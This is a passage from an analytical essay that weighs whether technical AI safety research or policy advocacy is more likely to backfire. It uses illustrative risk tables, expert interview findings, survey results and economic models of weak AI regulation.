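The most serious objection to the case for advocacy is that advocates don't control what politicians do with their support. They may ask for a binding limit and get a voluntary accord, or persuade a government that AI is dangerous and find that it responds by racing to build AI first. In July 2025 Karnofsky said that moderate attempts at regulation had met "incredible hostility", although several states have passed laws since. He thought the technical news had been somewhat better, because researchers had spent over two years studying models capable enough to be informative but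 too weak to take over.

### How each side depends on the other

Karnofsky points out that governments respond to alignment results. The effect of research therefore depends on policy, and comparing the risks of research and advocacy separately overlooks this. A promising result might persuade a government to require the new method, or persuade it that no rules are necessary, so technical researchers take political risks even if they do no advocacy.

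*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* goes further, using its argument about cautious and reckless companies to conclude that strong research with weak policy is the worst combination, strong research with strong policy is good, and weak research with weak policy is in between. The essay doesn't discuss weak research with strong policy.

The table fills in the rest of the comparison with invented figures for the risk of catastrophe. These are based on the assumption that a powerful regulator without good research would rely on tests that miss the worst dangers and would officially approve unsafe systems.

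| | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak research | 20% | 22% |
| Strong research | 25% | 10% |

Strengthening research raises the risk by five percentage points if policy is weak, but lowers it by 12 if policy is strong. Strengthening policy raises the risk by two points if research is weak, but lowers it by 15 if research is strong. If both are weak, strengthening both cuts the risk in half.

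Somebody choosing what to work on has to guess how strong the other side will be. If *q* is the chance that policy will be strong, and *s* is the chance that research will be strong, the expected changes in risk, in percentage points, are:

effect of strengthening research = 5(1 − q) − 12q = 5 − 17q

effect of strengthening policy = 2(1 − s) − 15s = 2 − 17s

In this example, research lowers expected risk if the chance of strong policy is above about 29%, and policy work lowers it if the chance of strong research is above about 12%. The essay's author thinks research is already strong and policy is weak. If so, policy work is clearly the better choice here, but only because of the research others have done.

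Karnofsky's point makes the calculation harder, because research can change *q*, the chance of strong policy. If *q* is 20%, the expected risk is 20.4% with weak research and 22% with strong research. But if strong research shows politicians that AI is dangerous and doubles *q* to 40%, the expected risk falls to 19%. If it makes the problem look solved and halves *q* to 10%, the expected risk rises to 23.5%. In this example, whether strong research raises or lowers the risk depends on its political effect.

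The risk under strong policy and weak research might also be lower than 22%, because a regulator might not need sophisticated tests if it could limit how much computing power companies use. If the risk were 15%, policy work would always help, and research would help only if the chance of strong policy were above 50%.

Others will doubt the 25% figure for strong research with weak policy, since even reckless companies might adopt some safeguards. If the true figure were 17%, research would help whatever happened to policy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some support to the higher figure. Players reacted to what their opponent did, so one reckless company might make a careful rival less careful. But unlike companies, the players had no customers or reputation to protect.

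### What people in the field say

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study published by the research organisation FAR.AI. He looked for senior people with varied opinions and backgrounds, and for people he could easily reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, though many interviewees criticised it. McLean warns that his counts are minimums, because he didn't discuss every subject with everyone.

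When McLean asked people whether their favoured work could backfire, he often asked whether it might speed up AI capabilities. People commonly objected that all useful safety research can in principle help capabilities. Ajeya Cotra thought work was harmful if it added raw power without improving understanding or control, but worthwhile if it greatly improved them, even if it accelerated progress. She compared such work to clearing fog where cars are heading for a cliff, since the drivers will go faster but can also see the cliff.

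Interpretability was the most popular research direction, with six people in favour and two against. Four favoured testing models from the outside, and four wanted more governance research or technical work that would help governments. When asked how the field might prevent a catastrophe, seven emphasised regulation, while two said they were unenthusiastic about it. Ben Cottier, who favoured research on how to monitor large training runs, conceded that regulation could slow careful countries and let a reckless one build AGI first. Holly Elmore, who wanted more public outreach, accepted that AI safety might become partisan but thought the benefits outweighed that risk.

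McLean also asked about the field's mistakes. Five people thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist, and three complained that the field was too close to these companies. Three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, while one supported a pause. Another three said the field had neglected public opinion and government for too long. Adam Gleave thought the community had "quite possibly" been harmful for the world.

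These answers don't show that either side is safer. The most common complaint about backfire was about founding companies, which is neither alignment research nor advocacy, although people justified it partly as a way to do safety research. The interviews also ended before the political fights of 2025 and 2026, so opinions about advocacy may have changed.

A newer survey suggests that many people now want more advocacy. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees to choose up to three fields, out of 14, that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and US-China relations. About 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth. The 58 respondents had come by invitation, and one critic complained that they represented only part of the field. The organisers also didn't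 ask which fields were likely to backfire, and a field can need more resources whether or not it is.

During the 2023 debate about pausing AI development, Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, described two possible futures for AI safety. In one, the field attracts the best young researchers because its members know the most about the newest models, much as early hacker culture attracted programmers. When the public demands regulation, these people can make it work. In the other, AI safety becomes more like environmentalism. It reaches more people but drives away experts, and it obstructs useful alignment research as some environmentalists obstruct nuclear power. The laws it wins are full of loopholes because activists care more about making a statement than about the details.

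Ngo admitted that he was exaggerating, and one reader replied that his argument worked equally well in reverse. In the reader's version, the researchers make slow progress on interpretability and oversight, fail to prevent a disaster, and draw more talented people into capabilities work. The activists build a broad coalition, win laws and international agreements, and attract hundreds of billions of dollars, as the environmental movement did for clean energy.

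Ngo welcomed the comparison but thought alignment was harder to speed up with money than clean energy, because progress is harder to measure and the technology changes faster. He wanted people campaigning for a pause to consider how their campaign would affect the culture of the field, but he wasn't asking them to stop. His own later history of AI companies supports the reader's version, because it describes knowledgeable and enthusiastic safety researchers who helped build larger language models.

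### Differences within each side

Research projects can carry very different risks. In an interview with McLean, Ngo distinguished engineering, which makes AI systems more powerful without necessarily explaining them, from science, which helps people predict how the next system will behave. Most interpretability is science, while training a chatbot to please its customers is mostly engineering. Science can still help developers, as it did with the H3 design, but RLHF became part of a product with hundreds of millions of users.

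Some projects improve safety and capabilities through the same change. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* gives the example of an agent that better understands how the world works, which makes it more capable but also less likely to cause harm by accident. The paper recommends that safety researchers avoid such general improvements.

Casper makes a similar distinction, and would stop one kind of technical work but continue another. His own research is on removing dangerous abilities from AI models so that users can't easily restore them, even by downloading and retraining the model.

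Technical projects also differ in how much they depend on policy. Karnofsky compares protecting AI models from theft with protecting them from sabotage. If ten companies have similar models, a thief who can't steal from one will steal from another, so protection does little until every company has it. Protection from sabotage is useful even if only some companies have it, because there are then some AI systems people can trust. Suppose each company independently has a 30% chance of keeping attackers out. The chance that all ten prevent theft is less than one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one avoids sabotage is 97%.

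The differences within advocacy are at least as large. Suppose a transparency law stops 1% of careful developers' work and makes the rest 5% safer, while a pause in one country stops all their work. Suppose also that any displaced work goes to developers who are three times as risky. In the earlier model of displacement, if a tenth of the stopped work reappears elsewhere, the law reduces risk by about 6% and the pause reduces it by 70%. If half reappears, the law still reduces risk by about 4%, but the pause raises it by 50%. Someone who wants to avoid backfire therefore has good reason to prefer the law, while someone confident that little work will move has good reason to prefer the pause.

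*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* presents a model in which making computing power cheaper, for example through a government subsidy, can make developers safer or less safe, depending on whether extra computing power does more for safety or for performance. Under many of the model's assumptions, a government that subsidises one developer should choose the less safety-conscious one, because its more careful rival won't give up as much safety to compete.

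The details of a safety law can also reverse its effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The two companies share the revenue, and each can pay to make the system safer. If a weak law applies only to the specialist, the developer can spend less on safety because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference.

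In a simplified version of the model, each company earns 2 for every unit of safety in the finished product and pays the square of the number of units it adds. Without a law, each adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety level of 2. The table shows what happens under two possible laws.

| Law | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
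| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| The specialist's product must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| The developer must reach 1.2 and the specialist's product 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

The first law makes the product less safe because the developer earns more by leaving all the safety work to the specialist. The second law makes the product safer and both companies richer because each can rely on the other to do its part. In this example, a law that covers only the specialist backfires if its standard is between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, it changes nothing because the developer earns more by continuing to invest.

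These results depend on the assumption that customers will pay more for a safer product. That is plausible if the danger is bad medical advice, but much less so if the danger falls mainly on people who never bought the product.
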